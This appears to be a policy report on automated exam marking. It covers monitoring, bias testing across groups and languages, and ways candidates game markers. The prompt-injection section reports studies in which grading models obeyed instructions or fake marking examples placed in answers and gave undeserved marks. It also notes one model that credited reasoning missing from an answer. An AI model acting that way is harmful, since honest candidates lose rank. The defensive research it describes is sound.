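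Seeds, which are answers with an already agreed mark, are less useful for checking a machine than for checking a person. A human marker who gets a seed right on Monday may be tired or careless on Friday. A stable model will give the same seed nearly the same mark every time, so repeating the seed can show that the model has changed but adds no new evidence about its accuracy. The authority also needs people to mark fresh answers, drawn at random each day, without seeing the machine's mark.

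Suppose examiners mark 400 fresh essays a day. If the machine and the examiner each make independent errors with a standard deviation of 4 marks, the gap between their marks has a standard deviation of about 5.7. The average gap for the day has a standard error of 5.7/√400 = 0.28 marks, so the authority can reliably notice a shift of about 0.6 marks.

Problems that affect few candidates are much harder to detect. If 2% of candidates write in an unusual style that the machine misjudges, the day's sample will contain about eight of their essays. The average gap between machine and human marks on those essays is uncertain by 2 marks, so the authority would probably miss a gap smaller than 4. It can improve its chances by pooling several days' results and by sending human markers extra essays of any kind that was rare in the validation sample.

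ETS also recommends comparing the distribution of marks with what the authority expected and watching the share of answers that the machine can't score. These checks need no human marking and can run on every answer. An authority that expected about 5% of answers to get full marks would see on the first morning that the machine in the earlier table had given full marks to none.

Before marking starts, the authority should decide what findings from these checks will make it stop the machine marking, and who can give the order. Otherwise, officials will have to decide when exam results are due in days and too few human markers are available to take over.

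## Testing for bias between groups of candidates

An exam can be unfair to a group of candidates because of its questions or its marking. A physics question about a metro escalator may be harder for candidates who have never used one, and a machine may give an essay fewer marks because its writer grew up speaking another language. An authority has to test for these problems separately, since either can occur without the other.

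### Gaps in average scores

If rural candidates score ten marks less than urban ones on average, the exam may be biased against them, or it may be accurately measuring the effects of poorer teaching. Unequal access to AI tools may add to the gap. In *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams*, Shan (2026) reports that a teacher at a county school in Shandong described hardware and teachers' understanding of AI as obstacles. Unequal preparation is a serious injustice, but rewriting the questions or replacing the marking machine won't remove it.

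Equal averages are also weak evidence that an exam is fair. If only the strongest rural students stay at school long enough to sit the exam, they should score higher than urban candidates, but a biased exam could lower their average to the same level.

Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, call the raw difference in performance between two groups "impact". They insist on comparing candidates who have about the same knowledge and skill. Differential item functioning (DIF) is the difference that remains on a question in that comparison.

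### Finding questions that favour a group

The standard test for differential item functioning (DIF) is the Mantel-Haenszel method, published in 1959 for studies of disease. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) applied it to exam questions. The analyst sorts candidates by total score, then compares the two groups' odds of answering the question correctly among candidates with similar totals.

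In this invented example, 1,000 urban and 1,000 rural candidates answer the escalator question in a 100-mark paper.

| Total score | Urban, right | Urban, wrong | Rural, right | Rural, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 100 | 100 | 140 | 260 |
| 40 to 69 | 280 | 120 | 216 | 184 |
| 70 or more | 352 | 48 | 158 | 42 |

In the lowest band, the urban odds of success are 100/100 = 1 and the rural odds are 140/260 = 0.54, so the urban odds are 1.86 times as high. The ratios in the other two bands are 1.99 and 1.95. The method combines them into one figure:

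α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

For each band, A and B are the numbers of urban candidates who got the question right and wrong, C and D are the same for rural candidates, and N is the total. Here α = 132.4 / 68.4 = 1.936. A value of 1 would mean no DIF. ETS converts α to its own scale of difficulty:

Δ = −2.35 ln α = −2.35 × 0.661 = −1.55

The minus sign means that the question is harder for the rural candidates. In a simple version of ETS's flagging bands given by ACER, an Australian research organisation, DIF is negligible (A) if the size of Δ, ignoring its sign, is no more than 1, slight to moderate (B) if it is between 1 and 1.5, and moderate to large (C) if it is 1.5 or more. Flags B and C also require a statistically significant result. The stricter version in Winsteps' *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics* gives a C only if the size of Δ is also significantly greater than 1.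 The escalator question gets a C under both versions, as its Δ has a standard error of about 0.24.

Dorans and Holland also describe standardisation, whose result is easier to explain to the public. Overall, 73.2% of urban candidates and 51.4% of rural candidates got the question right. If the rural candidates in each band had done as well as the urban candidates in that band, 65.6% of all rural candidates would have got it right. So about 14 points of the 22-point gap are DIF, and the other 8 reflect the rural candidates' lower total scores. A real analysis would match candidates on their exact total score, because urban candidates may still be stronger than rural ones within a wide band.

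A flag doesn't prove that a question is unfair. In *Differential Item Functioning*, Briggs calls DIF necessary but not sufficient for bias. A question on a topic that many rural schools teach badly could be rated C and still belong in the exam. But escalators are not on the physics syllabus, so the setter should use a more familiar object. If candidates have already sat the paper, the authority should drop the question.

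Some flags are also false alarms. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* warns that when only about 5% of an exam's questions are flagged, chance may explain a sizeable share of the flags. Raising the threshold removes some false alarms but misses more real cases. Small pretests make real cases even harder to detect. With 200 candidates instead of 2,000, the standard error in the example would be about 0.76, and the authority could barely tell the result from zero.

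The method can also miss bias that runs through a whole paper, because it treats the total score as a fair measure of ability. This matters for papers written by a model. If a model gives every question a big-city setting, rural candidates may lose marks on all of them, their totals fall too, and no single question stands out. An authority can look for this bias by having rural teachers read the whole paper and by matching candidates on something other than the exam, such as school grades.

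### DIF in model-written questions

There is little published evidence on whether model-written exam questions favour particular groups. *Technical innovations and practical challenges in automatic item generation* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the review mentioned earlier, describes a study of personality statements written by GPT-3. The study found no DIF between men and women in 88% of the statements. Personality statements have no right answer, so the result is weak evidence about physics questions.

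*Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test (2025)* checked a model-written exam for bias and flagged two questions. However, it compared stronger students with weaker ones, so its results don't show whether the questions were biased by sex, region or language. One of the estimates was also impossibly large (76.6 on a scale where 0.64 counts as moderate to large), which suggests the calculation failed.

Language models might help find DIF before anyone sits the exam. *Finding Words Associated with DIF (2025)* trained models to predict DIF from a question's wording and identify the words responsible, first for women and men and then for eight pairs of groups. This would suit an exam that isn't pretested, like the gaokao. The models are trained on DIF in past questions, so they may miss new kinds of unfairness.

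### Comparing marks at equal quality

The equivalent test for marking compares the machine's marks for answers from different groups that examiners judged equally good. Suppose examiners gave 45 out of 60 to a set of urban essays and a set of rural essays, and the machine gives the urban essays an average of 43 and the rural essays an average of 41. The machine seems to put rural candidates at a two-mark disadvantage.

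But errors in the human marks can make a fair machine look biased. Suppose true marks within each group have a standard deviation of 8, examiners' errors have a standard deviation of 4, and rural essays are truly 4 marks worse on average. Real differences in quality then account for 8² / (8² + 4²) = 80% of the variation in human marks within each group. Among essays with the same human mark, the rural ones are truly 0.8 marks worse on average (20% of 4), because more of them were marked generously. A machine that gave every essay its true mark would therefore appear to mark rural essays down by 0.8. Comparing essays with the same average mark from two examiners would reduce this gap to about 0.4.

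The sample also has to be large. If the difference between the machine's mark and a person's has a standard deviation of 5.7, as in the example of live checks, an authority needs about 500 essays from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-mark gap.

### ETS's experience with e-rater

Testing companies found gaps of this kind long before chatbots. A 2012 study of the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, found that ETS's e-rater software tended to give higher marks than human markers did to essays from China, South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong. The Hechinger Report suggests that some candidates had memorised well-structured paragraphs, and that human markers noticed when these were off topic.

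ETS also found differences between groups in the GRE, a test for admission to American graduate schools. Ramineni and Williamson (2018) looked for the cause in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*. Human markers seemed to apply rules and conditions, while e-rater added up weighted features. According to Barkaoui and Woodworth, the study found e-rater less severe than human markers on language errors and too generous about organisation. The differences did not harm candidates, because ETS used e-rater only to check the human marks.

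### Race and sex

In 2024, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o mark 13,121 American school essays on a scale of 1 to 6 without telling it anything about the students. According to The Hechinger Report, its marks were about 1.1 points lower than human marks for Asian American students and about 0.9 points lower for white, Black and Hispanic students.

This comparison did not match essays on quality, and Asian Americans had the highest human average, 4.3 against 3.7 for all students. GPT-4o rarely gave the top mark, awarding three 6s while people awarded 732. If its marks rose by only 0.7 for each extra human mark, that alone would produce a gap of about 1.1 between human and GPT-4o marks at a human average of 4.3. But the same effect should have made the gap vary among the other groups if their human averages differed. Comparing essays with the same human mark would help to show whether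 this effect or bias explains the gap for Asian Americans.

The direction of the bias also varies between systems. A marking program based on BERT, a language model from 2018, gave Asian American students higher marks on a reading test than human markers did.

The results for sex are more reassuring. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mark 5,592 essays on six topics. The student's sex had no significant effect on the model's errors in most comparisons, and explained less than 1% of the variation in errors in the rest. They also cite an earlier study of GPT-4 that found no significant difference in bias by sex or first language.

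### First language and style

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) is the largest study of bias by first language. It tested Gemma 3, an openly available Google model, on 12,100 TOEFL essays, with 1,100 from each of 11 first languages, after the model had learned from 480 other marked essays. The public data give human marks only as low, medium or high. Within these bands, the model's marks averaged 0.55 standard deviations above the norm for German speakers, 0.23 below it for Chinese speakers and 0.34 below it for Japanese and Korean speakers. The model gave a high rating to 86% of the German speakers' essays that people had rated high, but to only 58% of the Chinese speakers'.

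Chinese speakers had written more of the 480 essays than any other group tested, so a shortage of training examples does not explain this. The width of the bands might explain it. Ranking the 11 languages by the share of essays that people rated high gives almost the same order as ranking them by how generously the model marked their speakers' essays (a rank correlation of about 0.96). If German speakers write excellent essays more often, their high-band essays are probably nearer the top of the band and deserve higher marks. Finer human marks would show how much of the gap is bias.

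Gayed also describes a smaller study in which Liu, Qi and Lu trained GPT-3.5 and tested it on 880 essays. The model gave higher marks than human markers did to speakers of all four languages tested. The gap was largest for German speakers, with a standardised mean difference of 0.29, about twice the usual limit.

In Yang and colleagues' study, first language mattered more than sex. In a separate session, GPT-4o tried to identify the writers' first languages. Among the essays where it was correct, its marks were further from human marks for non-native speakers than for native speakers, by an average of 0.21 on the six-point scale. The non-native speakers it recognised may have written the essays with the most unusual language, so this does not show that recognising them caused the errors.

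Language can affect marks even in subjects that are not meant to test it. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026) examined 116 German pupils' answers about why two astronauts can hear each other only when their helmets touch. Experts rated the physics from 0 to 2 and the language, ignoring spelling, from 0 to 4. Eleven scoring systems, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, then marked the physics. Among answers with the same expert mark for physics, each point lost on language raised the odds of a mark that was too low by a factor of 1.3 to 3.9. The effect was in the same direction for all 11 systems but statistically significant for only five. Good language did not consistently lead to marks that were too high.

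Rewriting an answer without changing its content avoids the need to match candidates. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 60 answers in standard English and made three versions of each, with grammatical errors, informal language or non-native phrasing. The researchers told both models to ignore style, but the rewritten essays still lost marks on average. The table shows these losses in marks out of 10.

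| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The models showed almost no bias in maths and programming, except that Qwen deducted 0.4 marks from maths answers with non-native phrasing. The study used only 20 essays, and the researchers wrote the "non-native" phrasing themselves, so the penalties for real candidates may differ. Some penalty for informal language would be right in an exam that tests formal writing. But the models did not follow a clear instruction, and an exam authority can't accept that in a history exam.

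Evidence on dialect is less direct. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English (2026)* found that six models all preferred to continue text in standard American English, even when it began in African American English. Grammar triggered this preference more strongly than other features of the dialect. The study did not involve marking, but a model with this preference might well treat dialect grammar as a mistake.

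Some studies find no bias. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, trained BERT on answers to 21 questions from California's school science test. When there were about 1,000 or more answers from English learners per question, the score gap between English learners and other students did not differ significantly between machine and human marking. Problems appeared when there were only about 200 such answers per question.

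In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a small bias when they deliberately trained BERT on few examples from the same test. English learners were already less likely to get full marks, and BERT widened that gap by 3.4% to 9.0%. Both studies are fairly consistent with the idea that a trained marker has trouble with good answers from a group when it has seen very few of them. An authority that trains a separate marker for each question can miss this shortage if it looks only at a large national total.

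### Candidates whom standard tests may miss

Most of these studies concern English. In China and other multilingual countries, an authority would need its own tests for several kinds of candidate.

**Regional and minority languages.** A candidate who speaks Cantonese or Uyghur at home may write standard Chinese with unfamiliar phrasing. Examiners from several regions could rewrite the same essays with and without such phrasing and compare the machine's marks, as Jadhav and colleagues did in English. If candidates answer in a minority language, the authority has to validate the machine again in that language. Translating the answers first may not be enough, because translation can hide weak writing or lose a good phrase. Machine-written questions also need checking in each language, since Han and colleagues describe a study in which models wrote better questions in English and German than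 in Hindi and Bengali.

**Handwriting and scans.** Rural candidates could lose marks if their schools use thinner paper or their exam centres have worse scanners. The authority can have people copy the same answers in neat and untidy handwriting, scan them at different qualities and see whether the marks change. It should also compare how often the machine misreads answers from each county. Human markers also give untidy writing lower marks, so they should mark the same copies for comparison.

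**Disabled candidates.** A candidate who dictates answers to a scribe may produce longer, looser sentences, and one with dyslexia may make many spelling mistakes. These groups are often too small for a statistical test to detect bias reliably. With 40 candidates and the same spread of differences as before, a machine could give each candidate almost two marks too few, and the authority couldn't tell this from chance. It is safer to have people mark all these candidates' answers.

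**Unusual but correct solutions.** A machine that relies on one model solution might give no marks to a valid alternative, such as one of the many Tianjin's maths markers found. This mainly hurts candidates whose teachers or textbooks use other methods. The authority can test the machine on correct solutions that are missing from its instructions, and send a person any answer that matches no listed method.

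A rubric may reward only approved opinions or examples from the majority culture. A candidate who draws on a minority tradition, or argues well for an unexpected view, can then lose marks for reasons unrelated to writing. Comparing the machine with human markers won't reveal this, because both follow the same rubric. The authority would have to ask a more varied panel to judge essays without the rubric. In their checklist for reviewing questions, Han and colleagues ask for diversity and no stereotypes, but also for content that does not challenge any existing law or mislead anyone about values. These aims can clash, because officials who read the last requirement broadly could exclude much of the diversity.

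### When fairness criteria conflict

People mean several things by fair marking, and a machine may not be able to satisfy them all.

| Criterion | What should be equal between groups |
|---|---|
| Equal results | Average marks or pass rates |
| Equal treatment | Average marks for equally good answers |
| Equal meaning | Average quality of answers with the same mark |
| Equal accuracy | Size of the marking errors |

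If one group's answers are better on average, marking everyone by the same standard will give that group a higher average mark. A raw gap in marks between groups is therefore a poor test of whether the marking is biased, although a government may still have good reasons to reduce the gap through schools or admissions rules.

Equal treatment and equal meaning conflict because marks contain errors. If the machine's errors are as large as the examiner's in the earlier example, urban essays are on average 0.8 marks better in true quality than rural essays with the same machine mark. Each extra machine mark corresponds to 0.8 marks of true quality on average, so adding one mark to every urban essay would make a given mark mean the same in both groups. But a rural candidate would then get a lower mark than an urban candidate for an equally good essay. Equal treatment is easier to defend for an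 exam that awards places, because candidates expect the marker to judge their work, not their group's average.

A machine's marks can also be right on average for every group but more erratic, and so less accurate, for one of them. Different fairness measures can therefore give different results for the same marks. In one set of essays from Yang and colleagues' study, first language had no significant effect by one measure but a significant effect by two others. When an authority sets its standard in advance, it should specify which fairness measure applies.

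### The bias of human markers

Supporters of machine marking can fairly reply that human markers are biased too. Feser and Tschisgale point out that physics teachers also undervalue good ideas expressed in weak language, and suggest that the difficulty lies in judging understanding through words. Guo and colleagues cite a study of a writing test in which the machine simply reproduced the human markers' bias against English learners.

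The reply is a good argument against assuming that human marking is fair. It also weakens the evidence that machine marking is fair, because a machine that copied human bias perfectly would show no difference between groups when candidates with equal human marks are compared. The best way to compare human and machine markers is to give both the same rewritten answers and see which penalises style more.

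A single machine's bias affects every candidate who writes in a way it marks too low, whereas bias varies between human markers. But an authority can measure the machine's bias more easily, by having it mark thousands of test answers overnight.

### What an authority can do

The authority can withhold each candidate's name, school and region from the model, as Chinese centres already do with human markers. This is worth doing because, according to *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning (2025)*, ChatGPT 3.5 changed its marks for essays when it was told the student's race, social class or type of school.

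The objection is that the writing itself reveals a good deal about the writer. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could often infer a writer's first language. Its average accuracy was 82%, which is worse than always guessing "native", because 90% of the writers were native speakers. But on the topic where a quarter of the writers were non-native, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 75% for always guessing "native". The authority also needs to keep information about candidates' groups in a separate file so that it can test for bias.

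Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite full-mark answers by other students in the style of English learners, then retrained the marking model with 20 of these added to the training data for each question. This reduced the extra gap in full marks on four of the five questions and slightly increased it on the fifth. Accuracy barely changed.

However, invented answers may reflect a stereotype of how learners write. The method also assumes that content can be separated from style, which is doubtful for essays. Retraining can also overcorrect. When Guo and colleagues used a small training set in which English learners had written half the answers, the typical gap between learners and others was 0.37 marks under the retrained model, compared with 0.49 under human marking. If the human marks were fair, the model favoured the learners.

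If a machine takes two marks from rural candidates, the authority could add two back. But then two identical essays would get different marks, and candidates would have a reason to lie about where they live. The gap may also be partly real, as in Gayed's study, and not every rural candidate writes in the style that the machine undervalues.

A correction that applies to everyone is easier to defend. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics (2026)* recommends using a small set of human-marked essays to correct a model's systematic errors, separately for each quality it marks. If a group loses marks only because the model gives too few high marks, this could close the gap without taking anyone's group into account. It won't help when the model gives different marks to equally good essays from different groups.

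The authority can **withdraw the machine** from one question, one subject or the whole exam. The main objections are that human markers are scarce, as described earlier, and may share the machine's bias. Withdrawing it only for the affected group would also mean that candidates in the same exam had different kinds of marker. Short of full withdrawal, an authority with enough markers could use the machine only to check human marks, as ETS did in the GRE.

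## Guarding against answers written to fool the marker

Candidates have always tried to work out what markers like. When a machine marks the exam, some tactics can earn marks that no competent reader would give. The table groups these tactics by the weakness they exploit.

| Tactic | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Padding and rare words | Good essays tend to be longer and have a wider vocabulary, so a machine may reward length and long words for their own sake |
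| Memorised templates | A prepared text with a few gaps reads fluently on almost any topic |
| Rubric phrases without substance | The words of a good answer usually come with its ideas, but a candidate can supply the words alone |
| Fluent nonsense | A machine may reward grammar and vocabulary in a text that means nothing |
| Prompt injection | A language model may obey text in the answer as if it were an instruction |

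These tactics differ from ordinary cheating, such as using a tiny camera and AI to find the answers. *AI cheating in exams* (Song, 2026) reports that the top scorer in South Korea's tax accountant exam confessed to doing this.

### Nonsense essays and older engines

The best-known test of marking engines with fluent nonsense came from Les Perelman, who directed writing programmes at MIT. In 2014, he and three students spent four weeks building BABEL, a program that generates a grammatical but meaningless essay from up to three keywords. All four marking engines they could access gave its essays high scores.

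One of these engines was ETS's e-rater, which they accessed by paying for an online practice version of the GRE. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, reports that 16 of 38 nonsense essays got the top mark of 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the limit of 1,000.

ETS responded with a detector. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) report in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* that the detector separated BABEL's essays from genuine ones without a mistake. It flagged 76 of 434,656 essays from real exams, and human markers had already given all 76 the lowest mark or judged them unmarkable.

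Perelman replied that no candidate can run BABEL in an exam room, so the detector solved a problem that didn't exist. But candidates can memorise long words and pad their paragraphs, and a detector for pure gibberish would probably miss that. Some evidence suggests that mild versions of the tactic gain few marks. Cahill and colleagues describe an ETS experiment that replaced up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer ones. The score stayed the same for 80% to 90% of essays. However, 5% of a 200-word essay is ten words, and a well-coached candidate could use many more.

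The next generation of essay markers, which used neural networks, had similar weaknesses. Shah and Singla (2020) found that adding unrelated material to an essay, even enough to change a quarter of it, did not lower its score and on average raised it.

### Padding and empty phrases with language models

Language models seem much harder to fool with padding. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, altered 545 short answers from a test of skills such as teamwork and rescored them with a marking system built on GPT-5 models. Before the changes, the answers averaged 3.11 out of 5.

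| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Repeat the whole answer | 2.82 |
| Name the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| Retell the scenario | 3.12 |
| Add a stock phrase about being respectful | 3.28 |
| Swap in an answer to another question on the same skill | 2.38 |
| Swap in an answer to a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

Retelling the scenario made answers 77% longer but did not raise their scores. Repeating the answer lowered scores, whereas in an earlier study of an older kind of marker it had raised them by almost a full mark on a six-point scale. The stock phrase raised scores slightly and narrowed their spread, which suggests that weak answers gained more than strong ones.

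This is encouraging, but Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test, and they designed the system to ignore writing style. A system that marks essays has to reward style to some extent. OpRaise's models, for instance, gave longer essays higher marks, as human markers did.

Small, cheap models may also miss obvious nonsense. The *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) describes a test in which some AI systems answered questions and others rated the answers. When the organisers turned the questions into nonsense, for example by shuffling the words, the average rating from their own basic evaluator fell only from 65 to 49. Some of the answers may have deserved credit for pointing out that the question made no sense, but the organisers doubted that this explained the small fall.

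Candidates can try different tactics on short factual questions. The National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the American licensing exam for doctors, has a system that marks a short answer by finding the most similar answer that people have already marked. In *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this system with thousands of answers simulating candidates who didn't know the right one. They then trained it on examples of these tactics and tested it again. The table shows how often it wrongly accepted the answers, with GPT-4 for comparison.

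| Tactic | Before training | After training on all three tactics | After training on the other two only | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy words from the question | 6% | 2% | 7% | 11% |
| Summarise the case in the question | 19% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| List several possible answers | 44% | 4% | 7% | 1% |

### Memorised templates

The Pearson Test of English (PTE), which people take for university admission or a visa, relies heavily on machine marking. Coaches and social-media influencers sell templates for its essays, with gaps for words from the question. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes Pearson's attempt to detect these templates. The software searches for passages that match a list of known templates or the question itself, then measures how much of the essay is left without them.

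In a test on 106 essays, the detector found 32 of the 55 that relied heavily on templates and wrongly flagged none of the other 51. With only 51 essays in that group, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%.

People find the judgement difficult too. Two human raters agreed only 77% of the time on whether an essay used a template. A rater who sees a template for the first time tends to assume the candidate wrote it, and recognises it as a template only after seeing nearly the same words in several essays.

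Detection rates rose each time Pearson updated the detector, then fell over the following months as coaches told their followers that the "algorithm" had changed and switched to new templates.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, which has no equivalent with a human marker, is possible because a language model receives the marking instructions and the candidate's answer as one run of text. If the answer contains something that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it.

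Karjus and colleagues added one such sentence to 100 of their Estonian year 9 essays and had GPT-4.1 mark them again, with no protection in its instructions. Every essay gained marks, with an average gain of 6.43 out of 27 and a maximum of 16. On a 60-mark gaokao essay, the average gain would be equivalent to about 14 marks, enough to move a candidate up nearly 4,000 places in the crowded part of Heilongjiang's ranking.

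*Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Automatic Grading Systems* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test so far. It covers three kinds of attack on five marking models, using 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions. The attacks were commands written by hand, text that another AI model refined by trial and error, and a long series of fake marking examples. On average, the attacks raised the mark 56.9% of the time.

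They also tested two defences: a warning in the model's instructions, and a guard, which is a separate program that screens answers before they reach the marking model. The table shows the average gain from hand-written commands as a percentage of full marks. The first column weights the four subject areas tested equally.

| Marking model | No defence | Warning | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61 | 55 | 2 |
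| Gemini 3 Flash | 43 | 32 | 5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 | 11 | 3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −2 | −3 | 0 |

Claude resisted the commands completely, so the choice of model matters a lot. But fake marking examples worked on all five models. Even with a warning, they raised marks by 12% of full marks with Claude and GPT-5 mini and by 40% with Qwen. With the guard, the gains were 4% to 9%. These figures slightly overstate how well the guard works, because they assume that every answer it catches gets the mark it would have had without the attack.

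The fake-example attack used 32 invented examples, far too many for a candidate to write by hand in an exam. A one-sentence attack, however, would easily fit in a handwritten gaokao script. The software that reads the handwriting would have to transcribe that sentence correctly, but it has to do the same for the rest of the answer.

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) reports a less worrying result, with a model rejecting more than 90% of fake answers, including some with injected instructions. The fake answers replaced the student's answer entirely, so there was no real work to give marks for, whereas Li and colleagues added their text to genuine answers. Some of the failures did not involve instructions. When an answer was almost empty, the model sometimes filled in the correct reasoning from the reference solution and gave credit for it.

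### Why national exams are a bigger target

A trick that fools the marker does more damage in a national exam than in a single classroom, because a tutoring firm can teach it to thousands of candidates, who then overtake honest ones in the ranking. Even a small gain is worth selling. The stock phrase in Walsh and Ivan's study raised scores by about 4% of the scale, which on a 60-mark essay would be about 2.5 marks, or nearly 700 places in Heilongjiang.

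The tactic also works every time on a fixed model. Human markers vary, so a candidate can't be sure a trick will work on the two who read the essay. The marking centre can also warn all its markers at once. Perelman cites a case at Brooklyn College, reported in 1983, in which readers of placement essays noticed a whole batch that used the same linking words in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. Once readers notice such a pattern, they can discount it for the rest of the session, whereas adjusting a model mid-season means re-marking every earlier answer.

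Tutoring firms need a way to find out which tricks raise marks. PTE candidates can retake the test, so coaches soon learn which templates still succeed. Coaches can learn far less from gaokao results, because a total for the whole Chinese paper reveals little about the effect of one phrase in the essay. But if the company that supplies the marking software also sells it to schools for practice, a firm could use it to test thousands of variations of an essay, as Perelman did on a small scale with e-rater.

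Coaching also favours families who can pay for it. Perelman points out that ETS told GRE candidates the marking emphasised critical thinking, although e-rater, which supplied half the score, could not assess it. Candidates who believed this would prepare for the wrong thing, while those in coaching classes learned to supply what the software counted.

### What schools teach

The harm to teaching is slower and possibly greater. Schools already prepare pupils for human markers, which isn't necessarily bad, because a good marker rewards good writing. If a machine rewards something else, teachers will come under pressure to teach that instead. Perelman predicts that pupils will spend lessons memorising word lists and learning to inflate their prose. Coaching would also make the machine less accurate, since length stops being a sign of quality once everyone has learned to pad their answers.

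With language models, the more likely danger is that pupils will learn to write like the model. Karjus and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays for the Estonian year 12 exam, using guidance based on the rubric, then mark them. It gave 19 essays the full 27 marks and one essay 26. With the same instructions, it gave real students' essays an average of 18.2. Nobody else marked the model's essays, so they may have deserved their high marks. But schools wanting good results could give pupils essays like these to imitate, and thousands of candidates would then write in much the same way.

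Pearson's experience is more hopeful and suggests that better marking can improve what coaches teach. After Pearson introduced the detector, online coaches increasingly told candidates that a template alone would not earn a high score, and that they had to address the question and write correct English. The evidence on both sides is thin, because Perelman's account is mostly a prediction and Samant and colleagues' account rests on their own reading of online videos and forums.

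### Defences and their limits

The first defence is to **treat the answer strictly as data**. The authority can put clear boundaries around the candidate's text, tell the model that everything inside them is only material to mark, and accept only a mark and the reasons for it from the model. In Li and colleagues' analysis of Qwen, a warning placed before the answer cut the model's attention to an injected command by about 55%, while warnings placed after it cut it by about 30%. The warnings barely changed the marks of honest answers.

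But a boundary is only another instruction, which the model may fail to follow. With warnings in place, attacks still raised the mark more than 30% of the time on most of the models. A scoring engine like the one in Texas avoids this weakness because it has no written instructions for a candidate to override, though padding might still inflate its marks.

The authority can also **screen for odd answers** before marking, and check the model's reasons afterwards for signs that it followed an instruction in the answer. Li and colleagues found that some models mentioned their "updated" instructions. The main limit of screening is that it tends to miss unfamiliar kinds of attack. One guard caught 96% of the hand-written commands but less than 7% of the other two kinds of attack.

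Screens also flag honest candidates. The better guard's accuracy figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.4% of ordinary answers. In a province with 720,000 candidates, that would be about 2,900 people for a single question. If one candidate in 10,000 tried an injection, the guard would catch about 68 of the 72, so about 98% of the flagged candidates would be innocent. A screen might flag someone for quoting a command in an essay about obedience, or for using the same memorised quotations as other students of the same teacher.

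For this reason a flag should never lower a mark by itself. It should **send the answer to a person**, who can ignore an injected sentence and mark the rest. The random sample that people mark can also reveal a new tactic that triggers no flag. If one candidate in 1,000 uses such a tactic and people read 1% of 720,000 essays, about seven of the 7,200 they read will contain it. An injected command would stand out on the first reading, and the authority could then search every answer for similar ones. A good template is harder to spot, because seven copies shared among hundreds of markers may look original. Software that compares answers across the province would help markers see the pattern.

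Another option is to **mark with different kinds of system**, which may be fooled by different answers, and have a person read any answer on which they disagree. In the medical results, lists of answers fooled the Board's original system most often but almost never fooled GPT-4, which did worst with words copied from the question. If their mistakes were independent, both systems would accept only about 0.4% of the lists and 0.7% of the copied words. When Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues instead combined their trained system with four similar models, the error rates fell only slightly, from 2–4% to 1–4%.

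As with answer keys, however, two quite different systems may make the same mistakes, such as rewarding answers for their length. A human marker differs from the machine much more than a second system would, but pairing the two, as described earlier, saves less labour.

Before each exam season, the authority should **have a team try to get undeserved marks from the system**. ETS did something like this in a study published in 2001, when it invited experts to write essays that e-rater would score wrongly. They found it easier to get a score that was too high than one that was too low, and repeating the same paragraphs was enough to get a high one. A team today could add padding, templates, stock phrases and instructions to the model to real answers from earlier years, and measure how much each raises the mark. The team should include people who know how tutoring firms work.

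A hostile team can test only the tactics it thinks of. Training the medical system on two tactics helped a great deal against lists of answers, which were not in its training data, but not at all against copied words. Pearson's falling detection rates also suggest that passing a test one year is weak evidence that a system would pass the next year.

Finally, the authority can **keep the prompt secret**, along with the model's name and version. This makes it harder for a tutoring firm to build a copy of the marker to practise on. But Li and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know the model, the rubric or the prompt, and many of the attacks still worked. Candidates also need to know what earns marks, so the authority can publish the rubric and examples of good answers while withholding the prompt. It should assume that the prompt will eventually leak.

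## Correcting results and deciding who answers for errors

Some errors are found only after marking has finished, or after candidates have their results. The exam authority must then identify whose marks are wrong and repair the damage, often while universities are already making offers. It must also decide who pays, which is harder when one company built the model and another ran it.

### From the first suspicion to new results

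An authority that suspects an error should pause the process before trying to fix anything. It can hold back unpublished results or, if results are already out, ask universities not to turn anyone away because of the affected paper. It should also keep copies of the answers, the marks, the model version and the model's instructions, because a supplier that corrects the fault straight away may destroy the only means of reproducing the error.

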